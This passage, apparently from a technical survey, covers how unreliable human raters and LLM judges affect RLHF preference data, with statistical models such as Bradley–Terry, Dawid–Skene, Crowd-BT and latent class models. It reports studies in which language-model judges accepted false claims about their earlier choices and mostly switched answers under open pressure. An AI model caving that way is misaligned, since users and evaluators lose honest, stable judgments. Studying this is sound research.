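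A repeat rate of 68% is compatible with real preferences. Leaving ties aside, suppose that a rater has an 80% chance of choosing a particular one of the two answers each time, independently of the previous choice. Two choices will then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The Bradley–Terry model represents such a rater with a reward difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that wavering can reveal a weak preference worth training on, but they object that fitting a standard model treats all wavering as weak preference, even when it comes from the wording of the question.

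### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice when someone reverses their stated choice, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. In the original experiments, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had preferred a face they had not chosen.

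Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's early dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed only the answer they had selected and asked them to justify it. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

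One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus, the "morning star", came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then replaced this with an answer stating that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Only 42 of the 200 justifications drew on the swapped answer like this, while 69 fitted the participant's original choice and 71 were too vague to match to either.

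These results are better evidence about people's explanations than about their labels. Participants chose before the swap, and ordinary labelling does not involve secretly reversing a choice. The 69 justifications that fitted the original answer suggest that many people remembered what they liked about it, even though they didn't object to the swap. The experiment does show that asking raters to confirm or explain a choice is a poor way to check it. Raters might miss fewer swaps if labelling tools kept both answers on screen.

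Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. When Wu removed the reasons and left only the choice in the conversation, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure was far more effective than false information. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time.

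### Training on corrupted labels

Wu reversed a random share of the training labels in the same Anthropic dataset to see how unreliable labels affect a reward function. Wu fitted reward functions based on two language models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion, and tested them on unaltered labels. The tests measured accuracy and the *reward margin*, which is the average difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and reversing about 33% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy fell much more slowly. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 4.5 points with 30%, and 17.4 points with 50%, where the labels carry no information.

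Wu considers this a hidden failure, but the Bradley–Terry formula predicts much of it. If raters choose the first answer with probability p and a random share s of labels is reversed, the new probability is

½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½).

With 30% of labels reversed, a 73% preference becomes 59%, and the fitted reward difference shrinks from 1 to 0.37. For any s below one half, random reversals shrink the gaps in reward but, given enough data, don't change the ranking of any pair. With limited data, smaller gaps make the ranking harder to learn. They also weaken the reward relative to the KL penalty in training, though developers can partly compensate by lowering λ.

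Errors do more damage when they cluster on particular pairs. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins (close pairs) or the 30% with the largest (clear pairs). For DeBERTa, reversing the close pairs changed which answer the reward function preferred in 40% of test cases, compared with 23% for the clear pairs. Real errors plausibly cluster on close pairs too. Reversing labels also made the reward functions rely more on length. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

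Finally, Wu used the corrupted reward functions for *best-of-N selection*, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers, let each reward function choose among up to 64 of them, and scored its choice with a reward function trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, even though every reward function's own scores kept rising with N. The highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first eight, so a developer who watched only those scores would see apparent progress even from a useless reward function. Because the scorer was also fitted to raters' labels, the experiment measures how much of the original signal survives rather than how well that signal matched any objective.

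### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements between raters in two datasets where several people judged each pair. Excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and identified ten likely causes, several of which can apply to the same pair.

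| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

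In an ambiguous prompt, the user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A rater could reasonably prefer either, depending on what they thought the user wanted.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table supports this only in part, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the raters. A disagreement about length may reflect taste or a shortcut, as in the earlier example of accuracy and length. Zhang and colleagues do show that standard reward functions handle disputed pairs poorly. Even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority vote, these functions scored the two answers about as far apart on disputed pairs as on pairs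 where raters agreed.

### Confident wording

Most raters make some of the same mistakes, so disagreement between raters doesn't reveal them. Hosking and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by instructing language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. They then asked online workers to look up the facts and mark factual errors, and checked a sample of the answers themselves.

| Style of answer | Workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
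|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained the most errors, and workers reported the fewest in them. Even if every error they reported was real, workers caught at most about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in normal ones and 9% in assertive ones. The exact rates are dated and uncertain, because the models were much weaker than today's and the researchers who supplied the reference answers also wrote the paper. The pattern still matters for rater models because a confident tone changed what people believed about the facts. A rater who prefers an assertive answer may value accuracy as much as anyone but have missed the errors.

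Ratings also depended on the task. Overall scores followed specific faults more closely when the raters had just checked for those faults. When other raters scored quality without a checklist, refusals lowered their scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

### Could working conditions bias labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another possible source of shared error. Raters who work under sustained stress, or who repeatedly read distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They present no direct evidence for this hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it is unclear how far it applies to people who compare chatbot answers.

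The effect of strain on raters' choices could persist even in large datasets. If a fraction f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall chance rises by fδ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use illustrative values such as f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15. These move an evenly split pair from 50% to 53%, which adds ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, to the fitted reward difference. In the ideal result of reinforcement learning, this multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over the other by e^(0.12/λ), or about 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

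Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift. If raters at the same company also tend to make similar errors, their labels provide less information than the number of raters suggests. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels would be about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels. If the hypothesis is right, raters' preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing content. Companies could test this if they recorded what each rater saw and when.

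### Four explanations for the same vote

Suppose someone asks about a medicine's side effects. The first answer lists every known risk in a confident tone, and the second is short and reassuring. Of 100 raters asked which answer is more helpful, 60 choose the first. This split could come from random error, a systematic shortcut, different readings of the question, or different values.

| Explanation | What happened | Same choice if asked again? | What would change the vote? |
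|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Every rater leans slightly towards the first answer | About 52% of the time | Nothing beyond chance, though more votes would measure the lean better |
| Systematic shortcut | 60 raters trusted the confident tone and missed a wrong dose | Usually | Checking the facts, or rewriting the answer in a cautious tone |
| Differing readings | 60 raters took "helpful" to mean informative, and 40 took it to mean comforting | Usually | Defining "helpful" |
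| Differing values | 60 raters think patients should hear every risk, and 40 would rather spare them the worry | Usually | Choosing different raters |

A retest can identify random error, which would give a 52% match rate by the same calculation as before. It can't distinguish between a shortcut, a misreading and a sincere judgment, since raters may repeat all three equally reliably. Telling those apart requires changing the task, such as by asking a clearer question or showing a version of the answer that differs only in tone.

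Data about raters capture some of the differences in their values. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But rater traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Even the differences between these groups could partly reflect how people understood "harmful" rather than what they value.

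## Can a rater's reliability be estimated together with the quality of the answers?

When developers fit the Bradley–Terry model to pooled labels, a careless rater's label counts as much as a careful one's. They could give reliable raters more weight, but measuring reliability seems to require knowing which answers are better, which is what the labels are meant to establish. Researchers in education and medicine were estimating two such unknowns together decades before developers began training chatbots.

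### Models from testing

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of how students answer test questions:

P(correct) = σ(θ − d),

where θ is the student's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A student whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 answers correctly 73% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a student and a question as the two competitors. Nobody observes θ or d, but a table of who got which questions right is enough to estimate both, apart from a constant added to all of them. Models of this kind, in which each response depends on a hidden trait and on parameters such as difficulty, are *item response models*.

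Later versions added more parameters. *Discrimination*, β, multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty, giving σ(β(θ − d)). If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the chance of a correct answer is 88% when β is 2 and 55% when β is 0.2, so a question with a low β reveals little about a student's ability. Another version adds a floor for guessing, such as 25% on a question with four options. For essays, where the marks also depend on the examiner, some models subtract the examiner's *severity* from θ − d. An examiner with a severity of 1 would cut a 73% chance to 50%.

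These parameters have counterparts in the rating of chatbot answers.

| Parameter | In a test | When raters score answers | When raters compare two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | The student's ability | The answer's quality | The gap in reward |
| Discrimination | How well a question separates students | How closely a rater's scores follow quality | How sharply a rater's choices follow the gap |
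| Severity | How strictly an examiner marks | How low a rater's scores run overall | None |
| Difficulty | How hard a question is | How hard an answer is to judge | Mostly how small the gap is |

A rater's severity doesn't affect comparisons, because a harsh rater marks both answers down by the same amount. This is one advantage of preference labels over scores.

### Reliability without an answer key

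In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model for a harder case, in which nobody knows the correct responses. In the *Dawid–Skene model*, each item has a true category, and each rater has a table of probabilities for reporting each category given the true one. For preference labels, the categories are "first answer better" and "second answer better". A rater who is right 90% of the time when the first answer is better, but only 60% of the time when the second is, leans towards the first position. A single accuracy is enough to describe a rater without such a lean.

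Agreement between raters reveals their accuracy. If two raters with accuracies η₁ and η₂ make their errors independently, the chance that they agree satisfies

2 · P(agree) − 1 = (2η₁ − 1)(2η₂ − 1).

Suppose three raters label the same large set of pairs. The first and second agree on 74% of them, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The left side of the equation is then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, respectively. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives (2η₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so the first rater's accuracy is 0.9. The same method gives accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 for the second and third raters, without using the correct label for any pair.

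This calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it overestimates their accuracy if they share mistakes. The square root could also be negative, since accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene approach to chatbot training. It estimates each rater's error table together with the hidden true preferences, then gives more reliable labels more influence. It assumes that every pair of answers has a true preference. The basic Dawid–Skene model also treats all pairs as equally easy to judge, which is a poor fit for comparing answers.

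### Two ways of being unreliable

*Crowd-BT*, which dates from 2013, combines the Dawid–Skene and Bradley–Terry models. A rater follows the reward with probability η and reverses it otherwise:

P(first chosen) = η σ(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − η) σ(r₂ − r₁).

An η of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, ½ gives random choices, and 0 gives a rater who reverses every choice. Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, stress that a "fully reliable" rater, with an η of 1, considers each pair carefully but can still pick the worse answer when the two are close. The constant error rate in the 2017 work on video clips is a special case of Crowd-BT in which every rater has the same η. If one label in ten is a coin flip, that η is 0.95.

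The *Boltzmann-rational model* instead gives each rater a discrimination:

P(first chosen) = σ(β(r₁ − r₂)).

Here a β of 1 gives the Bradley–Terry formula, 0 gives random choices, and −1 gives an adversary who prefers worse answers.

| Gap in reward | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 88% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 80% | 99% |

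The Crowd-BT rater never gets above 80%, however obvious the better answer is. This model fits someone who sometimes clicks the wrong button or misunderstands which answer to mark. The Boltzmann-rational rater struggles with small differences but recognises large ones. On close pairs the models are nearly indistinguishable, since a Crowd-BT rater then behaves like a Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 2η − 1. Developers therefore need some obvious pairs to tell the two models apart. Hosking and colleagues included such pairs by using answers to the wrong prompt, and their raters judged these almost perfectly, so reversals must have been rare in that group.

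The choice of model affects the inferred rewards because the two models penalize mistakes differently. Suppose a rater picks the worse of two answers whose rewards differ by 10. With the η and β from the table, this label adds 1.6 to the Crowd-BT loss and 5.0 to the Boltzmann-rational loss. One mistake on an obvious pair can therefore shift the Boltzmann-rational estimates much further than the Crowd-BT estimates.

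In a third model, FactorBT, a rater either follows the reward or responds to features that the developers consider irrelevant, such as an answer's position on the screen. It can represent a rater who uses length as a shortcut only if the developers first decide that length is irrelevant.

### Expectation-maximisation

Rewards and reliabilities are hard to estimate at the same time because they multiply each other, and the likelihood may have several peaks. A standard remedy is *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which introduces hidden quantities that would make the problem easy if they were known and alternates between two steps. The E-step calculates the average values of these quantities given the current estimates. The M-step uses those averages to improve the estimates.

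*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses EM to fit the Boltzmann-rational model. Its algorithm, BoRaEM, has one hidden quantity for each label. This quantity lets the algorithm replace the logistic curve with a parabola, whose highest point has a simple formula. It does not describe anything about the rater.

1. Set every reward to 0 and every rater's β to 0.8.
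2. In the E-step, take each label's current reward gap, d, which is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. Multiply it by the rater's β to get z, and calculate the weight κ = tanh(z/2) / (2z), or ¼ if z is 0. Close pairs get the largest weights.
3. In the M-step, look for the rewards and reliabilities that maximise the sum of ½βd − ½κβ²d² over all labels. For fixed rewards, the best β for a rater is Σd / (2Σκd²), summed over that rater's labels. For fixed reliabilities, the best rewards solve a set of linear equations. Alternate between these two updates until they settle.
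4. Shift the rewards so that they average zero, rescale them to a standard size, and adjust each β to compensate.
5. Return to step 2 until the average log-likelihood rises by less than one millionth.

If a rater has labelled four pairs, each with a current gap of 2, and chose the better answer three times, the values of d are 2, 2, 2 and −2, which add up to 4. With β at 0.8, each κ is 0.2075, so the new β is 4 / (2 × 16 × 0.2075) = 0.60. If the rewards stay fixed, the next round gives 0.56, and β approaches 0.55, where the model predicts the observed 75%.

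Four labels are not much evidence, so Shejole and colleagues also pull each β towards zero. This reduces the first update from 0.60 to 0.46. With forty labels in the same proportions, the update would be 0.58.

The reliabilities then affect the rewards, because each answer a rater chooses gets credit in proportion to that rater's β. Labels from a rater with a β of zero have no effect, and if β is negative, choosing an answer counts as evidence against it.

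EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can stop at a solution that is not the best one. Shejole and colleagues prove that each M-step comes close to its own best solution under narrow conditions. Their proof requires rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, a range in which even a rater with a β of 1 would pick the better item at most 55% of the time.

### Spammers and adversaries

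Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two datasets with known correct answers, so the results measure how well it recovers those answers and not just its predictive accuracy. In the first, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two people looked older, and the researchers knew everyone's actual age. In the second, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read, and the passages had standard reading levels. The table shows how often each method put two items in the right order.

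| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Modelling rater reliability improved results by 0.2 percentage points on faces and by up to 2 points on passages. The gain on faces may be small because the people who collected that dataset had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs. BoRaEM's main advantage over Crowd-BT on faces was speed (7 seconds instead of 138).

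The differences grew when Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad raters to the faces data. Some chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. At most, these bad raters made up 44.4% of all raters. BoRaEM and two similar methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while the plain Bradley–Terry model deteriorated substantially.

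The formula for reversed labels shows why. If 44.4% of labels come from adversaries who reverse their choices, a 73% preference shrinks to 52.6% in the pooled data. If those labels come from random choosers instead, it shrinks only to 62.8%. A model with a separate β for each rater can give no weight to the random choosers' labels, and can reverse the adversaries' labels and use them.

Estimating reliability also adds a parameter for each rater, which can make the estimates worse when labels are scarce. In simulations with few labels and no adversaries, the plain Bradley–Terry model did better than BoRaEM and Crowd-BT.

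### Label errors in language-model training

*Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, or LCPO, brings the Crowd-BT model into the training of language models. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, treat the correctness of each label as the hidden quantity. If the current model puts the chance that the chosen answer is better at p, the E-step gives the label a probability of being correct of

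w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

For a rater with η = 0.9, a label to which the model assigns a probability p of 0.9 gets a weight w of 0.99. A label with p = 0.02 gets a weight of only 0.16, so training pushes the model towards the opposite choice. The M-step trains the language model with these weights and sets each rater's η to the average w of their labels.

Cao and colleagues added this procedure to Direct Preference Optimization and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference system. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

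The training data did not identify raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one person and achieved these gains without knowing which raters were reliable. The method could only discount labels to which the model assigned low probability, and some of those may have been correct labels that it had not yet learned to predict. The Mistral result also depended on the starting value of η. Starting at 0.9 gave 35.5%, while starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31%.

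In a separate test, the researchers simulated one or two raters by adding errors to copies of a dataset. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, which the researchers defined by agreement with GPT-4o. Their proof that the method finds the true η assumes that the model already gives the correct preference probabilities.

### Scale and sign

The Boltzmann-rational formula depends only on the product of β and the gap in reward. Doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all predictions unchanged, as does any other factor c:

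(β/c)(c·r₁ − c·r₂) = β(r₁ − r₂).

Researchers fix the scale by convention to get a single solution. BoRaEM rescales the rewards so that the average of their squares is 1, and other methods give the hidden trait a variance of 1. A β of 0.5 therefore means only that a rater's choices follow the rewards half as sharply as those of a rater with a β of 1. The scale in Crowd-BT can't be set by convention, because η also puts a ceiling on accuracy, and comparing raters' choices on close pairs with their choices on obvious ones reveals the scale.

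The convention fixes only the overall scale. A rater may choose consistently because they have strong preferences or because they make few errors. The Boltzmann-rational model gives all raters the same rewards, so it always attributes consistent choices to reliability.

The sign raises a more serious problem. Reversing every reward and every β also leaves the predictions unchanged:

(−β)(−r₁ + r₂) = β(r₁ − r₂).

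The model fits the data equally well if most raters are reliable, or if most are adversaries and the ranking of the answers is reversed. Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity, with η replaced by 1 − η. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that this matters in reinforcement learning, because the two fits would train a model towards opposite goals.

Researchers normally choose the solution in which most raters are cooperative. Starting every β at 0.8 usually leads to that solution, and some methods require every β to be positive. But if most raters are adversaries, this choice is wrong. In one of their simulations, Shejole and colleagues drew each β at random between −1 and 1, so reliable raters and adversaries were equally common, and the labels alone could not be used to tell which group was reliable. They also found that starting from β or −β gave identical performance on the faces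 data. Since the two starts lead to opposite rankings, their evaluation presumably corrected the direction. A few questions with known answers would determine the sign without assuming that most raters are cooperative.

### Answers that are hard to judge

Differences between raters are only part of the story if some items are harder to judge for everyone. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add the item parameters from testing to the Dawid–Skene model. The chance that a rater judges an item correctly becomes

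λ + (1 − λ) σ(δ(a − d)),

where a is the rater's ability, d the item's difficulty, δ its discrimination and λ the chance of guessing correctly. The rater has one ability for items that truly belong to the category and another for those that do not.

They compared 18 versions of this model on about 4,000 dental X-rays, which the same five dentists had each checked for early decay. For each version, they simulated new datasets from the fitted model and compared them with the real one. The p-values in the table are the shares of simulated datasets in which a statistic was at least as large as in the real data, so values near zero indicate a poor fit.

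| Model | Positive votes per dentist | Positive votes per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 0.462 | below 0.001 |
| With difficulty | 0.468 | 0.218 |
| With difficulty and discrimination | 0.046 | 0.289 |
| With difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.120 | 0.01 |

The Dawid–Skene model reproduced how often each dentist reported decay but not how their votes split on individual X-rays. It predicted less agreement than the dentists showed. Han and colleagues count the other three models as passing, and all 14 remaining versions failed. At the common threshold of 0.05, however, only the version with difficulty alone passes both checks. On a second dataset, where nearly 200 online workers judged whether one sentence implied another, the versions without guessing again came closest to the real votes. These checks show that a model reproduces the pattern of votes, but not that it finds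 the right diagnoses.

The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for the difficulty of telling apart answers with similar rewards. But two answers can also differ greatly in quality and still be hard to compare, for example if the decisive error lies deep inside a long proof. The raters then split almost evenly, and both Crowd-BT and the Boltzmann-rational model assign the answers similar rewards. A separate difficulty parameter for each pair would not solve this, since a small gap in quality and a hard comparison produce the same split.

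### Raters with few labels

Many raters label only a few answers, which makes individual estimates unreliable. A common remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each rater's estimate towards the average for all raters, and pulls harder when there are fewer data. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to scores on a 100-point scale. Each rater gets a straight line that converts the reward function's output into that rater's scores. The offset captures how high the rater's scores run overall, and the slope captures how strongly they respond to reward. The final estimate is

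ω × (the rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the uncertainty of this rater's estimate. If τ² and V are both 4, the result lies halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average. With four times as many ratings, V falls to about 1 and ω rises to 0.8.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 people from the PRISM dataset by predicting scores that the fit had not used.

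| Method | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| The same line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the same line for everyone, and by 9.7% on the harm ratings in PluriHarms. It needed about five ratings per person to help, while separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20. But it made predictions worse for 28% of the people in PRISM. Raters with unusual standards and few ratings are most at risk of worse predictions, because shrinkage pulls their estimates furthest from their true values.

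The better predictions did not change how the answers ranked, because a line with a positive slope preserves the order of its inputs. The reward function picked the preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs both before and after. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, and Raj found this gain even after scrambling the rewards so that they carried no information. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning which raters generally give high scores, which helps predict a rater's next score but not which answer is better.

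### Language models as judges

Language models that judge answers also differ in reliability. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combines their scores using the *graded-response model*, an item response model for rating scales. The chance that a judge gives an answer of quality θ at least rating k is

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(βθ − b_k),

where each judge has a discrimination β and a threshold b_k for every step on the scale. A lenient judge has low thresholds. The method fits these parameters by EM and then estimates each answer's quality, giving each judge influence roughly in proportion to β². A judge with half the discrimination of another therefore counts about a quarter as much. AGORA also uses correlations between criteria, so a high score for coherence can raise the estimate for relevance.

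On a five-point scale, AGORA has five parameters per judge for each criterion, while the Dawid–Skene model has 20 because it treats the ratings as unordered categories. Having fewer parameters should help when data are scarce. Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from a set of ten language models and compared the combined scores with human ratings of summaries, chatbot replies and translations. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 would mean the same order as the human ratings.

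| Method | Summaries (50 / all 1,600) | Replies (50 / all 360) | Translations (50 / all 19,725) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

AGORA did best in every column, but never beat the simple average by more than 0.03. With 50 items, the Dawid–Skene model did worse than the simple average on all three datasets. Giving judges different weights, instead of only adjusting for how each one uses the scale, accounted for between 0.004 and 0.015 of AGORA's correlation.

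Ahn also converted the scores into comparisons and fitted the Boltzmann-rational model with a separate β for each judge. Compared with the plain Bradley–Terry model, this raised the correlation from 0.543 to 0.557 on the full set of summaries but lowered it from 0.359 to 0.349 on the full set of translations. A pairwise version of AGORA reached 0.558 on the summaries and 0.363 on the translations. Ahn acknowledges that none of these methods removes a bias that all the judges share.

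### What the estimated reliability measures

In all of these models, a rater's reliability is their agreement with a common reward that the model estimates from everyone's labels. This agreement reflects the rater's accuracy only if the common reward is close to the objective. Suppose nine raters always choose the longer answer, while a tenth always chooses the more accurate one. The estimated reward will follow length. If the longer answer is more accurate in half the pairs, the tenth rater agrees with the estimated reward half the time and gets a β near zero, like a spammer who chooses at random. If the longer answer is more accurate in only 30% of pairs, the tenth rater gets a negative β, and the model counts their accurate labels as evidence for the opposite choice.

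The same thing can happen to raters who hold a minority view, perhaps because they belong to a group with different values. Whether it is a mistake to discount them depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. If the raters are extending the designers' judgment, their reliability depends on how well they agree with the designers, not with the other raters. If they have authority as representatives of a community, giving one rater a quarter of another's influence for disagreeing with the majority changes who is represented.

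## Can latent class models find the strategies raters use?

Reliability models compare every rater with one common reward, so a careful rater with unusual standards can look careless. A *latent class model* instead assumes that raters fall into a few unobserved groups, each with its own way of choosing. One class might judge responses by accuracy and another by length. Developers use the labels to estimate how each class chooses, how large it is, and which raters are probably in it.

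### Assigning raters to classes

Suppose there are S classes. Class s contains a share π_s of all raters, and P_s(y) is the chance that one of its members gives the label y. If a rater has given the labels y₁ to y_T, the likelihood of those labels is

L = the sum over s of π_s · P_s(y₁) · P_s(y₂) · … · P_s(y_T).

Each product is the chance that a member of class s would give all of this rater's labels. The sum averages over the classes because nobody knows which one the rater belongs to. In a typical version, each class follows the Bradley–Terry formula with its own reward function. Developers look for the shares and reward functions that maximise the total of ln L over all raters, usually by expectation-maximisation, with class membership as the hidden quantity. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the rater belongs to class s:

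π_s · P_s(y₁) · … · P_s(y_T) / L.

Take a rater who has judged ten pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate, and who picked the longer answer eight times. Suppose that 70% of raters belong to an accuracy class, whose members pick the longer answer in such pairs 20% of the time. The other 30% belong to a length class, whose members pick it 80% of the time. The two terms of the sum are then

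- length class: 0.3 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0020
- accuracy class: 0.7 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8² = 0.0000011

and the rater belongs to the length class with probability 0.9994. Every choice of the longer answer multiplies the odds of the length class by four, and every choice of the more accurate answer divides them by four. After a single choice of the longer answer, the probability would have been only 63%.

The near-certainty depends on these being the only two classes, because the calculation compares them only with each other and doesn't show whether either one fits. For example, a rater who picked the longer answer five times out of ten would keep the starting probabilities of 30% and 70%, even though members of either class would split ten choices evenly less than 3% of the time.

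A latent class model also doesn't show why a rater picked the longer answers. Raters who value length and raters who use it as a shortcut to judge quality belong to the same class if both pick the longer answer 80% of the time. Researchers may name this a "length class", but the name only describes the pattern of choices.

### How many classes?

Adding a class never lowers the highest likelihood that a model can reach, so likelihood alone can't determine how many classes to use. Researchers therefore penalise complexity, commonly by choosing the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC equals k ln N − 2 ln L for a model with k parameters, N observations and a total likelihood of L. Researchers can also choose the number of classes that best predicts held-out labels. Extra classes also make fitting harder. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) warn in *It's not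 that I don't care, I just don't care very much* that the algorithm often stops at an inferior solution or gives two classes the same values.

A model that fits the data better may barely improve forecasts. The two-class model above predicts that a new rater will pick the longer answer 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of the time. A model without classes, in which everyone picks the longer answer 38% of the time, gives the same forecast. But the two-class model assigns twelve times as much probability to the labels of the rater in the example, because it accounts for one person repeatedly picking the longer answer.

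This problem is familiar in *choice modelling*, the study, in economics and transport research, of how people choose between products, routes or services. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, explain that researchers fit mixture models to each person's whole sequence of choices but usually apply them to single choices by new people. A revised version, *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025), reports that in a vaccine survey with five choices per person, only 2% to 8% of the mixture models' gain in fit helped predict single choices. One mixture model improved the fit by 1,475 points but gave new respondents' actual choices no higher average probability than the model without a mixture.

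Mixture models help predict a person's choices once some of their earlier choices are available. For the rater who picked the longer answer eight times, the predicted chance of picking it in the next pair of this kind rises from 38% to 80%. The best number of classes may differ between predicting new raters and predicting further labels from known ones, so developers who choose that number by predictive accuracy should decide which they want to predict.

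### Attentive and random raters

The simplest mixture has one class of raters who read the answers and another who click at random. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) applies this idea to chatbot users who occasionally see two answers to their question and choose between them. These users know best what they wanted but have no particular reason to choose carefully.

Let p be the share of the population that prefers the first answer. A user with attentiveness α picks it with probability

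½ + α(p − ½).

An α of 1 means that the user chooses as the population would, and an α of 0 means that the user is equally likely to pick either option. This is the Crowd-BT formula with α = 2η − 1, except that Cai and Li don't allow α to be negative. In one version of their model, each user has one of two levels of attentiveness, and in another, attentiveness varies continuously.

Cai and Li have users compare answers from two language models, A and B. If people prefer A's answer in a share μ of all comparisons, a user with attentiveness α picks A with probability ½ + α(μ − ½). Developers can estimate α by counting how often each user picks A, without looking at the prompts or the answers. With μ = 0.74, a user with α = 0.98 should pick A in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with α = 0.2 in about 27.

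The counts alone do not determine both μ and α. Users pick A 60% of the time if everyone is fully attentive and μ is 0.6, but also if A is always better and everyone has an α of 0.2. Cai and Li therefore treat μ as known in their main analysis, and suggest estimating it by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons.

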